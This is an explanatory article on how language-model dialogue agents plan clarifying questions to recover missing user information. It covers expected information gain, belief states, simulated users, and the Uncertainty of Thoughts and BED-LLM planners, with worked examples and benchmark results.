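# How language-model dialogue agents plan questions to find out what they do not know about a user

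## What it means to ask for missing information

A dialogue agent is a program that carries out a task by conversing with a user. Today's agents usually run on large language models, which produce text in response to text. People often leave things out of their first message. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information, such as might be missing from "recommend a laptop", one of their examples. The models they tested asked for the missing information in fewer than 11% of those cases.

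An agent can answer that request by guessing. It might assume the person is a student on a modest budget and recommend a light 13-inch laptop. If the person edits video for a living and has $1,500 to spend, the recommendation is useless, even though it is fluent and nothing in the conversation shows the mistake. Or the agent can ask what the laptop is for, and then how much the person can spend, before answering.

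*Elicitation* means asking a person questions to get information they have not given. *Hidden information* is anything relevant to the task that the user knows or wants but has not mentioned, such as the video work and the $1,500 limit. Researchers who test agents write this information down as a list that the agent cannot see. Each item that a test can count, such as a budget or a deadline, is an *information unit*. The complete queries behind VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues' test, contain an average of 1.36 goals and 4.63 details, so an agent that gets a stripped-down version may have several units to recover. The agent also has a *question budget*, the largest number of questions or turns it may use, which is ten turns in VagueBench.

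As it asks questions, an agent may keep a *belief state*: the probability it currently gives each *hypothesis*, or possible answer to what it is trying to find out. Before its first question, the laptop agent might put 40% on office work, 30% on gaming, 20% on video editing and 10% on everything else. If the user replies "mostly cutting footage", the agent moves nearly all of the probability to video editing. Many agents don't keep a belief state and just write the next question.

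### Three kinds of gap

In "help me work on this text", another example from Zhang and colleagues, the goal is unclear. The person may want a translation or a summary, and the agent should find out which before asking about length or tone. "Recommend a laptop", by contrast, has a clear goal but lacks details.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with information removed, draws a related distinction between ambiguous requests, which have several complete answers depending on how one reads them, and underspecified requests, which nobody can complete without the missing fact. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study only underspecified problems, where they can prove which facts an agent needs to reach a single answer. Everyday requests fit this scheme badly. An agent asked to recommend a laptop can always name one without knowing the user's budget, but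 it cannot solve an equation that is missing a necessary number.

Missing information is harder to get when the user could not state the preference even if asked. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, although it affects which terrain is safe to walk on. They sort the features of a product by what a person needs in order to form a preference. An agent can simply ask about price. For other features it has to show examples, because people recognise what they like when they see it, and some features it has to explain first.

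Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and none of them answered all ten questions outright. After asking for examples, they stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after asking for an explanation, they did so in 75%. The study was small and the shopping was imaginary, but sweaters are among the most familiar products, so people are unlikely to have firmer views about boots or laptops.

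Evidence from real use points the same way. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared the first version of each query with the version the researcher ended up with. In 176 of 203 pairs the final query contained something the first had lacked:

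- the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, in 45% of the 176;
- precise terminology in 37%;
- preferences about the answer in 33%.

Three people are a small sample, but the terminology figure is suggestive. These users rewrote their queries after reading an answer, and some may well have learned the right term from it, in which case asking them for the term at the start would not have worked.

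*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models as interviewers, attributes part of the difficulty of learning what users want to the fact that they "lack perfect introspection". Participants reported that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. Even with good questions, though, users may be unable to put some of what they want into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares 317 million human judgments of creative work with criteria that people can put into words, and finds that the criteria fail to account for part of the judgments, no matter how many are added.

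### How much a question is expected to tell

To choose between two questions by calculation, an agent needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*. If the belief state *b* gives hypothesis *i* the probability *b<sub>i</sub>*, its entropy in bits is

$$H(b) = -\sum_i b_i \log_2 b_i$$

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. The *expected information gain* of a question *q* is how much the question is expected to lower entropy, averaged over the answers it might get:

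$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\, H(b \mid a)$$

Here *p(a | q)* is the probability of answer *a*, and *H(b | a)* is the entropy that remains after it.

Suppose the agent has a shortlist of eight laptops, exactly one of which suits the user, and each is equally likely to be that one. The entropy, which measures the agent's uncertainty, is log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits. Four of the laptops have a dedicated graphics card. If the agent asks whether the user needs one, either answer leaves four laptops and 2 bits of entropy, so the agent gains 1 bit of information.

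Only one of the eight laptops has an 18-inch screen. If the agent instead asks whether the user wants that screen size, there is a 1 in 8 chance of a yes, which identifies the laptop and leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. There is a 7 in 8 chance of a no, which leaves seven laptops and log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81 bits. The expected remainder is 7/8 × 2.81, or 2.46 bits, so the average gain is about 0.54 bits, roughly half that of a question that halves the list. An agent that halves the list every time finishes in three questions. An agent that checks the laptops one by one needs about 4.4 on average, and with a budget of five it would fail to find the right one three times in eight.

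The word "expected" matters because a single answer can leave the agent less certain than before. Suppose the agent puts 90% probability on one laptop and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven, which gives an entropy of 0.75 bits. If it asks about the favourite and the user says no, the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) notes that observations can increase uncertainty while still providing information, and that the information gained equals the reduction in uncertainty when both are averaged over the possible results.

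The expected information gain also depends on what the user can say. If the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the gain from the graphics-card question drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. Asking about lug depth gains nothing if the user has never heard of it, because "I don't know" is equally likely under every hypothesis. Explaining lug depth first also gains no bits, but it makes the next question worth asking. Only an agent with *look-ahead*, which judges a question by the exchanges that could follow it as well as by its immediate answer, would have a reason to use a turn on the explanation.

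Bits also don't measure how important an answer is. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, imagine a recruiter who asks a candidate either whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can carry one bit, but only the answer about relocating helps the recruiter. The *value of information* captures this difference by measuring how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decision, in units of usefulness instead of bits. De Lima and Yang reserve the word elicitation for open-ended interviews, where there may be no decision to improve and no list of hypotheses to narrow. For example, a recruiter would not have listed "worked at NASA" as a hypothesis, but hearing it may change the rest of the interview.

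### Two ways to plan, and two meanings of "black box"

*Explicit planning* means choosing a question with a belief state and a stated scoring rule, which people can inspect to see why the question was chosen. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such planner, CUP. CUP starts each conversation with 300 candidate products or films, one of them the target, and gives each a probability based on how closely its description resembles what the user has said. A language model proposes several questions with answer options. CUP computes the expected information gain of each question, searches through simulated continuations of the conversation, and picks the question with the best long-run score. After the user replies, CUP removes the candidates that contradict the reply and reweights the others. It stops asking and recommends once one candidate reaches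 80% probability and the entropy has fallen below half its maximum.

*Black-box planning* means letting a prompted, reasoning or trained model produce the next question without a separate belief state or score. Ling and colleagues compare CUP with such agents, including one that simply replies and one that reasons in words about several steps ahead. A reasoning model may write that it should ask about the budget next because price rules out the most options, but it stores no probability for this claim that someone could check or change. De Lima and Yang observe that language models have no explicit information-seeking policy that would make their behaviour easy to predict.

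The border between explicit planners and neural networks that learn to ask questions is not sharp. In *What's to know?*, Abbasnejad, Wu and colleagues (2018) worked with a neural network that asks questions to identify an object in a picture. The network's knowledge is implicit in its weights, and they judged it infeasible to measure directly. They instead estimated the network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off, and used the spread of the results to choose the words of each question. Explicit planners also rely on a black box. CUP can only score the questions its language model proposes, so it misses the best question if the model never proposes it.

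*Black-box access* means using a model only through its text output, as customers of a commercial service often must. It concerns what the developer can see of the model, whatever the method of planning. CUP plans explicitly but needs only text from its language model, because its probabilities come from a separate program that compares texts. BED-LLM, another explicit planner, uses what Ling and colleagues call a "logit-based" calculation, which reads the numerical scores a model gives to possible next words. De Lima and Yang needed similar access because they used the probability that a model would say "Yes" when asked whether a piece of information was worth pursuing, and they ran their study on 11 models with public weights. A laboratory that has all of a model's weights and trains it to ask good questions can still be doing black-box planning.

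### Where the ideas come from

Expected information gain comes from statistics. In 1956 Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure what an experiment provides. The scientist starts with probabilities over some unknown quantity, and the experiment's value is the amount by which its result is expected to reduce their entropy. The formula above is the same measure, with a question as the experiment and the reply as its result. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to guide a decision, which is why the coffee question can score as well as the relocation question. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, notes that the quantity equals the mutual information between the unknown and the result, which is how much either one reveals about the other. It also notes that José Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification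 in 1979, in which information gain is the value of information to a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Statisticians still use the criterion widely, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

GUS, a travel-planning dialogue program from 1977, used a *frame*, a kind of form with *slots* for things like the departure city and the date, each with its own question. Early commercial systems followed a simple rule, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* as "ask questions until all the slots are full". That works when a designer can list the hidden information in advance and the system hears the answers correctly, but speech systems often misheard. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts word error rates at 15% to 30% in many real settings,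 and Williams (2010) concluded that a system can never know the state of a conversation for certain. To handle this uncertainty, researchers from about 2000 modelled dialogue as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. What the user wants is a hidden state, and each utterance is noisy evidence about it. The system keeps a belief state and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, which means judging questions by their value of information with look-ahead. In one tourist-information system, the reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus its length, so a question was worth asking only if it raised the chance of success enough to make up for the extra turn. Young and colleagues estimated that even a moderately large system could have more than 10<sup>10</sup> states, so designers used approximations that relied on the structure of a narrow task.

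### Simulated users

A *simulated user* is a language model that has the hidden information and answers the agent's questions in place of a person. In VagueBench, the simulated user has the complete query, reveals an information unit only when the agent's question matches that unit in meaning, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. Ling and colleagues gave a small model the target product or film and filtered its replies so that it could not reveal the name.

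Simulating users is older than language models, and researchers do it partly to save time and money. Young and colleagues reported that one common training method needed around 100,000 dialogues, far more than volunteers would sit through. Testing takes fewer dialogues, but still many. Ling and colleagues compared CUP with eight other methods on test sets containing 2,068 conversations. When Li and colleagues used real people to compare six elicitation methods, they recruited 388 participants, paid them about $12 an hour, and gave each one five minutes with the method under test.

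The other reason nearly all tests use simulated users is that researchers can check what each agent recovered and compare agents fairly. A real shopper has no list of information units to check against and will not have the same conversation with nine different agents. A simulated user is built with such a list and can bring the same needs to every agent. However, Young and colleagues warned that a system can excel with the simulator it trained on and do poorly with people.

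## Uncertainty of Thoughts, which simulates answers before asking

An agent can also simulate the user while it plans. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this idea in the first widely used explicit planner for language models. The method, UoT, has a language model predict how the user would answer each candidate question, then works out how far the answers would narrow the hypotheses before asking one.

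A 2023 method cited in *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) selected questions by expected information gain before UoT did. But *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) calls UoT influential, and researchers still measure new planners against it, as *InfoGatherer* (2026) does on legal and medical cases. UoT's original scores come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They are useful for comparing methods that ran on the same model, but they don't show what agents can do now.

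### How UoT chooses a question

UoT starts from a list of hypotheses, such as the diseases a patient might have, and treats them all as equally likely. That list is its belief state. Each turn then goes like this:

1. A language model reads the conversation and the current list, and proposes three questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the list into the hypotheses under which the user would say yes and those under which the user would say no.
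3. For each of the two answers, the model proposes three follow-up questions and sorts the shortened list again. It continues until the tree is three questions deep.
4. UoT scores every question in the tree by how evenly it splits its list, and passes the scores up to the three original candidates.
5. The agent asks the candidate with the highest total, removes the hypotheses that contradict the user's real answer, and starts again.

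If no branch runs out of hypotheses early, the tree for a single turn contains 129 questions (3 + 18 + 108), and the user sees only one of them.

The scoring is simple because every hypothesis comes with a definite yes or no. In that case the expected information gain equals the entropy of the answer, so the most informative question is the one whose answer the agent is least able to predict. If *p<sub>Y</sub>* is the share of the list on the yes side and *p<sub>N</sub>* the share on the no side, the gain is −*p<sub>Y</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>Y</sub>* − *p<sub>N</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>N</sub>*. Hu and colleagues divide this by a term that grows as the split becomes less even:

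$$R(q) = \frac{-p_Y \log_2 p_Y - p_N \log_2 p_N}{1 + |p_Y - p_N| / \lambda}$$

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.4. An even split still scores 1, but the score falls much faster than the gain as the split becomes less even. The earlier question about the 18-inch screen, which only one laptop in eight has, has a gain of 0.54 bits but scores 0.19. They added the term because the gain alone did not separate good questions from mediocre ones sharply enough, and to discourage very specific questions while the list was still long.

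The paper's evidence for the sharpening is thin. Across five test sets, the biggest improvement came in a guessing game with 111 items, where GPT-3.5 won three more games with the sharpened score than with plain information gain. In troubleshooting, it did slightly worse with the sharpened score.

To pass the scores up the tree, UoT adds to each question's own reward the value of what would follow:

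$$V(q) = R(q) + p_Y \bar{V}_{\text{yes}} + p_N \bar{V}_{\text{no}}$$

Here $\bar{V}_{\text{yes}}$ is the average value of the three follow-up questions after a yes, and $\bar{V}_{\text{no}}$ is the corresponding average after a no. Both are zero at the bottom of the tree.

### Four diagnoses

Chopra and Shah (2025) build on UoT in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*. They use the example of a patient who has flu, pneumonia, enteritis or asthma. If all four are equally likely, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

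If the agent asks whether the patient has difficulty breathing, a yes leaves pneumonia and asthma, and a no leaves flu and enteritis. This even split of the four diagnoses gains 1 bit of information. A second question that separates the remaining two gains another bit, so after two questions the agent has gained 2 bits and always has its diagnosis.

Suppose the agent asks about diarrhoea instead, and only enteritis would produce a yes. This question separates one diagnosis from the other three and gains 0.81 bits. One time in four the agent is finished. Otherwise three diagnoses remain, and the best second question separates one of them from the other two, for 0.92 bits. The total is 0.81 + ¾ × 0.92, or 1.5 bits. It falls half a bit short of 2 because half the time the agent still has two diagnoses left after its second question. Sharpening lowers the total for this opening from 1.5 to 0.74,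 while the total for the other opening stays at 2.

These totals assume that the agent asks the best follow-up question, but UoT averages over all the follow-ups it has simulated. Suppose the model proposes three follow-ups for a patient who has trouble breathing. Asking about fever might separate pneumonia from asthma, but asking about a cough, or about breathlessness on the stairs, would get a yes in either case. The average gain is then a third of a bit. If the same happens on the no side, the breathing question is worth 1.33 bits. The diarrhoea question keeps its 1.5 bits as long as all its follow-ups separate something, so without sharpening the agent would choose it, even though it is the worse opening question. Sharpening happens to prevent that in this example, because the breathing question then scores 1.33 and the diarrhoea question 0.74.

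Arnould and colleagues object to averaging because an agent would never ask the weak follow-ups, so these should not count against a good opening question. Their planner counts only the best follow-up. Hu and colleagues had already tested that variant, however, and with GPT-4 it did worse than averaging on four of five test sets, by 2 to 7.5 percentage points, and tied on the fifth. They also ran the comparison with GPT-3.5, but those figures are hard to use because they put UoT at 62.2% on the 111-item game, while the same paper reports 44.2% elsewhere. Averaging may do better because the agent generates new questions on the next turn, so the best follow-up in the simulation may not come up again. That follow-up may also have looked good because the model sorted the hypotheses wrongly, and both problems affect an average less.

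### The 2024 experiments

Hu and colleagues tested UoT on five datasets. Two are versions of Twenty Questions. Common has 111 animals, places, foods and objects, and Things draws on a collection of 1,854 objects, which Chopra and Shah say was filtered to 200. DX and MedDG are sets of medical consultations, and FloDial covers 153 faults in cars and laptops. GPT-4 played the user throughout. In the main condition, called *closed-set*, the agent knew the full list of possible answers.

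The table gives the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4, acting as the agent, found the right answer within the allowed number of questions. With direct prompting, the model just writes the next question.

| Dataset | Question budget | Direct prompting | Planning Prompting | UoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 50.5 | 38.7 | 71.2 |
| Things | 20 | 30.5 | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| DX | 5 | 91.3 | 58.6 | 97.0 |
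| MedDG | 5 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 88.0 |
| FloDial | 20 | 43.7 | 39.2 | 67.3 |

UoT also finished sooner. On FloDial its conversations averaged 11.8 turns, against 17.1 for direct prompting.

Across these five datasets, the average gain over direct prompting is 14.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 38.1% is an average of relative gains across five models, with and without the list. For instance, Llama 3's rise from 11.1% to 26.1% on FloDial without the list counted as a 135% improvement. The earlier workshop version of *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, 2024) reported 57.8%, probably because weaker models had more to gain. PaLM 2, one of the older models in the final paper's appendix, rose from 7.9% to 75% on DX.

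Planning Prompting is the most important baseline for comparing explicit with black-box planning. Another language model looks ahead, but in free text and without a score. In the first four turns of Twenty Questions, its instructions are to narrow the range of answers, preferably by half. From the fifth turn, it lists the three most likely answers, simulates the rest of the game for each, and picks the most promising question. GPT-4 did worse with this prompt than with no planning on all five datasets. The design may be partly to blame, since a model that simulates only three answers will tend to ask questions that confirm one of them instead of dividing the whole list. The result also comes from one prompt on one old model, so it is weak evidence about present-day reasoning models, which are trained on long stretches of planning.

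UoT writes 129 questions per turn, so it might win just by doing more computation. To test this, Hu and colleagues compared it with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores a tree of options and rates them itself. They adapted Tree of Thoughts by telling the model to halve the list, and deepened its tree until both methods used about the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At roughly 9,200 tokens, UoT succeeded in 54.4% of Twenty Questions games and the adapted tree in 40.9%. UoT also led by 92.5% to 86.7% in diagnosis and, more narrowly, by 66.0% to 63.7% in troubleshooting. A version of UoT that uses fewer tokens by discarding the worse half of its questions at each step also beat the adapted tree at equal token use.

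Uncertainty of Thoughts also tests each method with the other's scoring. Giving the adapted tree UoT's reward raised its success rate from 33.8% to 45.3% in Twenty Questions and from 60.3% to 66.0% in troubleshooting, but by only half a point in diagnosis. Replacing UoT's reward with the model's own ratings lowered its success rate by 5.9 points in Twenty Questions, 2.7 in diagnosis and 1.3 in troubleshooting. UoT still outperformed the adapted tree with self-ratings, so the reward formula cannot be the whole explanation. The sorting step probably accounts for much of UoT's advantage. UoT's prompt tells the model to write out which hypotheses fall on each side of a question, count them, and keep the two counts within one of each other. If the model complies, every candidate question already splits the hypotheses almost evenly, so the formula has little effect on which one is chosen.

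Looking further ahead helped more in diagnosis than in troubleshooting. In troubleshooting, direct prompting reached 43.7%, an agent that scored only the immediate answer reached 63.5%, and the full method reached 67.3%. In diagnosis, direct prompting averaged 81.8% over the two medical datasets, the one-step agent reached 82.6%, and looking three steps ahead raised that to 92.5%.

Later researchers have mostly reproduced UoT's advantage over direct prompting. Chopra and Shah re-ran both methods on the same five datasets, and with GPT-4o, UoT scored higher on all of them, by 6.5 to 16 points. With Llama 3.3, it did worse on DX, scoring 79.8% against 88.5% for direct prompting. Its successful diagnoses took 1.7 turns on average, against 3.2 for direct prompting, which suggests that it sometimes settled on a disease too early. Chopra and Shah's own planner explores only the promising parts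 of the tree and needs about a tenth as many calls to the model as UoT.

### What UoT takes for granted

UoT's largest assumption is that the model starts with a list of possible answers. Hu and colleagues also tested an *open-set* version, in which the model invents five or ten hypotheses and revises them every turn. With GPT-4, this version still beat direct prompting by 5 to 22 points, but UoT's score on DX fell from 97.0% to 49.1%. On four of the five datasets, GPT-4 did at least as well when given the list without the planner as it did when using the planner without the list. In DX, the doctor chooses among five diseases. Someone asking for help with a text or a holiday has no such list and usually has several information units to give, whereas UoT looks for a single answer.

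UoT also assumes that a request is missing information. In VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues found that it asked questions on 56.4% of requests that were already complete.

The assumption of equal probabilities is easier to drop. The mathematics allows any starting probabilities, and Hu and colleagues used equal ones because they had no better estimate. Cui and colleagues prove that even splits are optimal if the probabilities are equal and the agent can ask any question. But suppose that it is flu season and the patient above has a 70% chance of flu and a 10% chance of each other disease. A question that singles out flu then provides 0.88 bits of information on average, and the breathing question provides 0.72. An agent that asks about flu first needs 1.5 questions on average, while one that splits the list evenly always needs two.

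Cui and colleagues compared methods by the item that took each one longest to identify, rather than by the average. With GPT-4.1 and 100 diseases, UoT needed up to 13 questions. Their own method, which picks questions partly at random so that no item is consistently hard, needed 12.2. The difference grew when some diseases were more urgent than others, because UoT scores questions only by the bits of information they yield and can't take urgency into account. With the number of questions weighted by urgency, the worst case was 110 for UoT and 78 for their method. They also noticed that favoring even splits leads UoT to questions such as whether the item's name begins with a letter from A to M, which divides the items evenly but is useless to ask a patient.

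A yes/no answer can provide at most 1 bit of information. In MedDG the simulated patients reply in their own words, but UoT still classifies each reply as yes or no. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) compared UoT with simpler methods that look only one question ahead. UoT had the higher success rate when all methods were limited to yes/no answers, but the simpler methods did better when they could use free-text replies.

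A more damaging problem is the rule that an answer removes every hypothesis it contradicts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. Arnould and colleagues tested the rule by running their own version of UoT, which takes the best follow-up instead of the average, on the Common dataset with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. It split the list almost ideally, averaging 7.2 turns per game when perfect halving of 111 items takes about 6.8, but it found the item in only 60.4% of games, barely above the 57.7% of direct prompting. They then let a contradicted item keep 30% of its weight and let the agent stop at 80% confidence. Success rose to 90.1%, but games took 12.8 turns on average. *BED-LLM* (2025) also drops the assumption that each hypothesis determines the answer.

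The rule is especially risky if the user makes mistakes, because one wrong reply can permanently remove the true answer. Hu and colleagues checked a tenth of the conversations and found that GPT-4, playing the user, replied correctly 93.7% of the time in Twenty Questions and 92.9% in troubleshooting. If errors are independent, the chance of seven correct replies in a row at 93.7% is about 63%. Some errors do no harm, though, because GPT-4 plays both sides and may, for example, class a tomato as a vegetable both when planning and when answering. If the agent asked a person who considers a tomato a fruit whether it is a vegetable, the person would answer no, and the agent would cross tomato off its list.

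## BED-LLM, which treats each question as an experiment

Someone thinking of a tomato might answer either yes or no to "Is it a vegetable?" The planner in *BED-LLM*, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, allows for this by estimating how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. Uncertainty of Thoughts (UoT) instead assigns each hypothesis a definite yes or no.

BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that grew out of Lindley's work. In a conversation, the method needs a *prior*, which is the agent's belief state before it asks a question, and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of each reply if a particular hypothesis is true. The agent uses these to calculate the expected information gain of every question it is considering, then asks the one with the highest gain.

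Suppose the user is thinking of either a tomato or a carrot, with equal probability. When asked whether the item is a vegetable, people thinking of a tomato say yes 60% of the time, and people thinking of a carrot say yes 99% of the time. If the user says no, the probability of a tomato rises from 50% to about 98%.

### Uncertain answers and informative answers

The formula for expected information gain given earlier measures how much a reply reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis. The same quantity can also be written in terms of the reply:

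$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(a \mid q) - \sum_i b_i\, H(a \mid i, q)$$

Here *H(a | q)* is the entropy of the answer as the agent now predicts it, and *H(a | i, q)* is the entropy the answer would still have if the agent knew that hypothesis *i* was true. The two forms are equal because the total uncertainty about the hypothesis and the answer together is the same in whichever order one counts it:

$$H(b) + \sum_i b_i\, H(a \mid i, q) = H(a \mid q) + \sum_a p(a \mid q)\, H(b \mid a)$$

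Moving one term from each side to the other gives both versions of the gain.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the second form with a game in which the agent has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. The figures are invented and given in bits.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left once the person is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
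| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy of 0.97 bits corresponds to a 40–60 split, so the agent can barely predict whether the man is European. Given his identity, it can nearly always predict the answer, which removes almost all of the uncertainty. His answer about metal is initially about as hard to predict, but learning that he is Barack Obama would hardly help the agent guess which kind he prefers. The agent would therefore learn almost nothing about who he is from his answer.

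A planner that looks only for unpredictable answers would therefore rate the metal question almost as highly as the European one. UoT has this weakness because it treats answers as definite, which amounts to filling the third column with zeros. A question about ice cream has the same problem as the metal question if the agent's job is to recommend films. People's favourite flavours vary a lot, so the reply is hard to predict, but the agent learns nothing about films from it.

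### Why the method measures uncertainty over answers

The two forms give the same number only if all the probabilities come from one consistent model, and language models are not consistent in this way. A model gives the same pair of person and answer a different probability depending on whether it names the person first and then predicts their answer, or predicts an answer first and then names a person who fits. The designer of a planner has to choose one order, and that choice determines which entropy the planner must calculate.

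Entropy over hypotheses is hard to estimate from a language model. In a talk on BED-LLM, *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth (2026) gave the example of a model asked to name someone known for contributions to the arts but not to science. In 200 independent attempts, it named only six people, and it named Vincent van Gogh 93 times. These frequencies have an entropy of about 2 bits, the same as if only four people in history fitted the description and all four were equally likely. With longer hypotheses, such as a paragraph about someone's taste in films, the model's probabilities mostly reflect the many ways of wording the same thing.

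Entropy over answers is much easier to estimate, because there are only two or three possible replies, or five in a multiple-choice question, and the planner can read the probability of each from the model's scores for the next word. BED-LLM therefore uses the model's probabilities only for answers and builds its list of hypotheses separately. As Rainforth summed it up, the agent doesn't need good uncertainty estimates for the hypotheses if it can get them for the answers.

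The advice reverses when the answers are more complex than the hypotheses, for example when a user replies at length and the agent only has to choose between two diagnoses. What counts as a hypothesis also matters. If an agent needs to find out what program a user wants, Choudhury and colleagues suggest treating the program's output, rather than its code, as the hypothesis, because many different pieces of code do the same job.

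### Sampling and filtering hypotheses

BED-LLM has no fixed list of possible answers. It rebuilds its belief state on every turn:

1. The language model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. It writes them in one batch, aiming for at least 15, with instructions to vary them.
2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how probable each of the user's earlier replies would be. BED-LLM rejects the hypothesis if any of those probabilities is below 20%.
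3. BED-LLM adds the hypotheses that survived from the previous turn and removes duplicates. If it still has too few, it samples again, up to three rounds in all.
4. It gives every remaining hypothesis the same weight.

The model then proposes 15 questions, and BED-LLM scores each one against the whole list of hypotheses and asks the one that scores best. A list of 15 hypotheses is short, but in one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, scoring five candidate questions against ten hypotheses ranked them in the same order as scoring them against 85.

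Leaving the conversation in the prompt does not ensure that the model takes it into account. In one test, the conversation had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom the filter removed. Choudhury and colleagues found that such contradictions, and premature confidence in a few names, became more common as the conversation grew longer. They suggest two reasons. First, good questions each cover a different feature, so the model has many unrelated facts to reconcile. Second, examples in a prompt seem to work mainly by drawing on what the model learned in training, which included nothing about this user.

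The filter is a compromise between strict elimination and a full Bayesian update. After a no to the vegetable question, it removes the carrot but keeps the tomato, because a user thinking of a tomato had a 40% chance of saying no. It then gives the same weight to a hypothesis that made the reply 25% likely as to one that made it 99% likely, so BED-LLM loses some of the information that a full Bayesian update would keep. As with UoT, a clear mistake by the user can still make BED-LLM fail, because it will reject the right hypothesis every time the model proposes it.

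### Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 assorted things. The agent knew the category but never saw the list. They report that BED-LLM beat direct prompting by a mean of 37.4 percentage points and did not do worse in any setup.

The table gives average success rates, in percent, after 20 questions when the same model asked and answered. The averages cover six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and two versions of Llama 3. In these runs, BED-LLM beat direct prompting by 40.4 points. The last column shows how long Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games.

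| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 35.8 | 28.2 | 27.0 | 26 min |
| Written reasoning before each question | 43.7 | 41.2 | 33.7 | 35 min |
| Most even split, assuming definite answers | 74.5 | 52.2 | 39.7 | 2 h 31 min |
| **BED-LLM** | 85.5 | 74.3 | 52.3 | 2 h 29 min |
| BED-LLM, scoring only the answer's entropy | 76.2 | 54.7 | 42.0 | 2 h 46 min |
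| BED-LLM, measuring uncertainty over hypotheses | 60.5 | 38.7 | 27.5 | 41 h 14 min |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 33.3 | 29.3 | 17.8 | 3 h 11 min |
| BED-LLM, with the model choosing the question | 50.2 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 45 min |

The filter matters most. Without it, BED-LLM does no better than direct prompting, because the agent picks questions to separate hypotheses that the user has already ruled out.

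In the last row, the model was given the same hypotheses and candidate questions as BED-LLM but picked the question it judged most informative. Success fell by 22 to 39 points, so these models were much better at proposing questions than at choosing between them.

Splitting the list evenly, as UoT tries to do, produces most of the gain on animals but only about half of it on celebrities and things. Most of the rest comes from subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the hypothesis were known. This takes almost no extra computation, because BED-LLM already needs the same probabilities to calculate the entropy of the answer.

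BED-LLM can find an item only if the model lists it as a candidate, which may be why "things" is the hardest category. Extra questions help only to a limited extent. When Choudhury and colleagues let Qwen2.5-72B continue to 50 questions, the other methods narrowed the gap with BED-LLM but did not close it.

### Film preferences

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film taste, which is harder to identify than an animal. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the ratings of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and had it write a paragraph describing each person's taste. A simulated user received one paragraph and answered five multiple-choice questions from the agent, each with a "none of the above" option. After every answer, the agent recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5.

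In this test, each hypothesis is a user profile. One example from Rainforth describes a fan of fast-paced thrillers who likes witty dialogue and memorable villains and is not fond of subtitles. BED-LLM aimed for at least five such profiles per turn and compared eight questions. With five equally weighted profiles, the agent's uncertainty is 2.3 bits, however varied people's tastes are. The profiles come entirely from the language model, whereas PEP, a later method, learns from other users which preferences tend to go together.

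With every model, BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, but the margin was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Scoring questions only by the entropy of the answer did no better than direct prompting, as the ice-cream example suggests.

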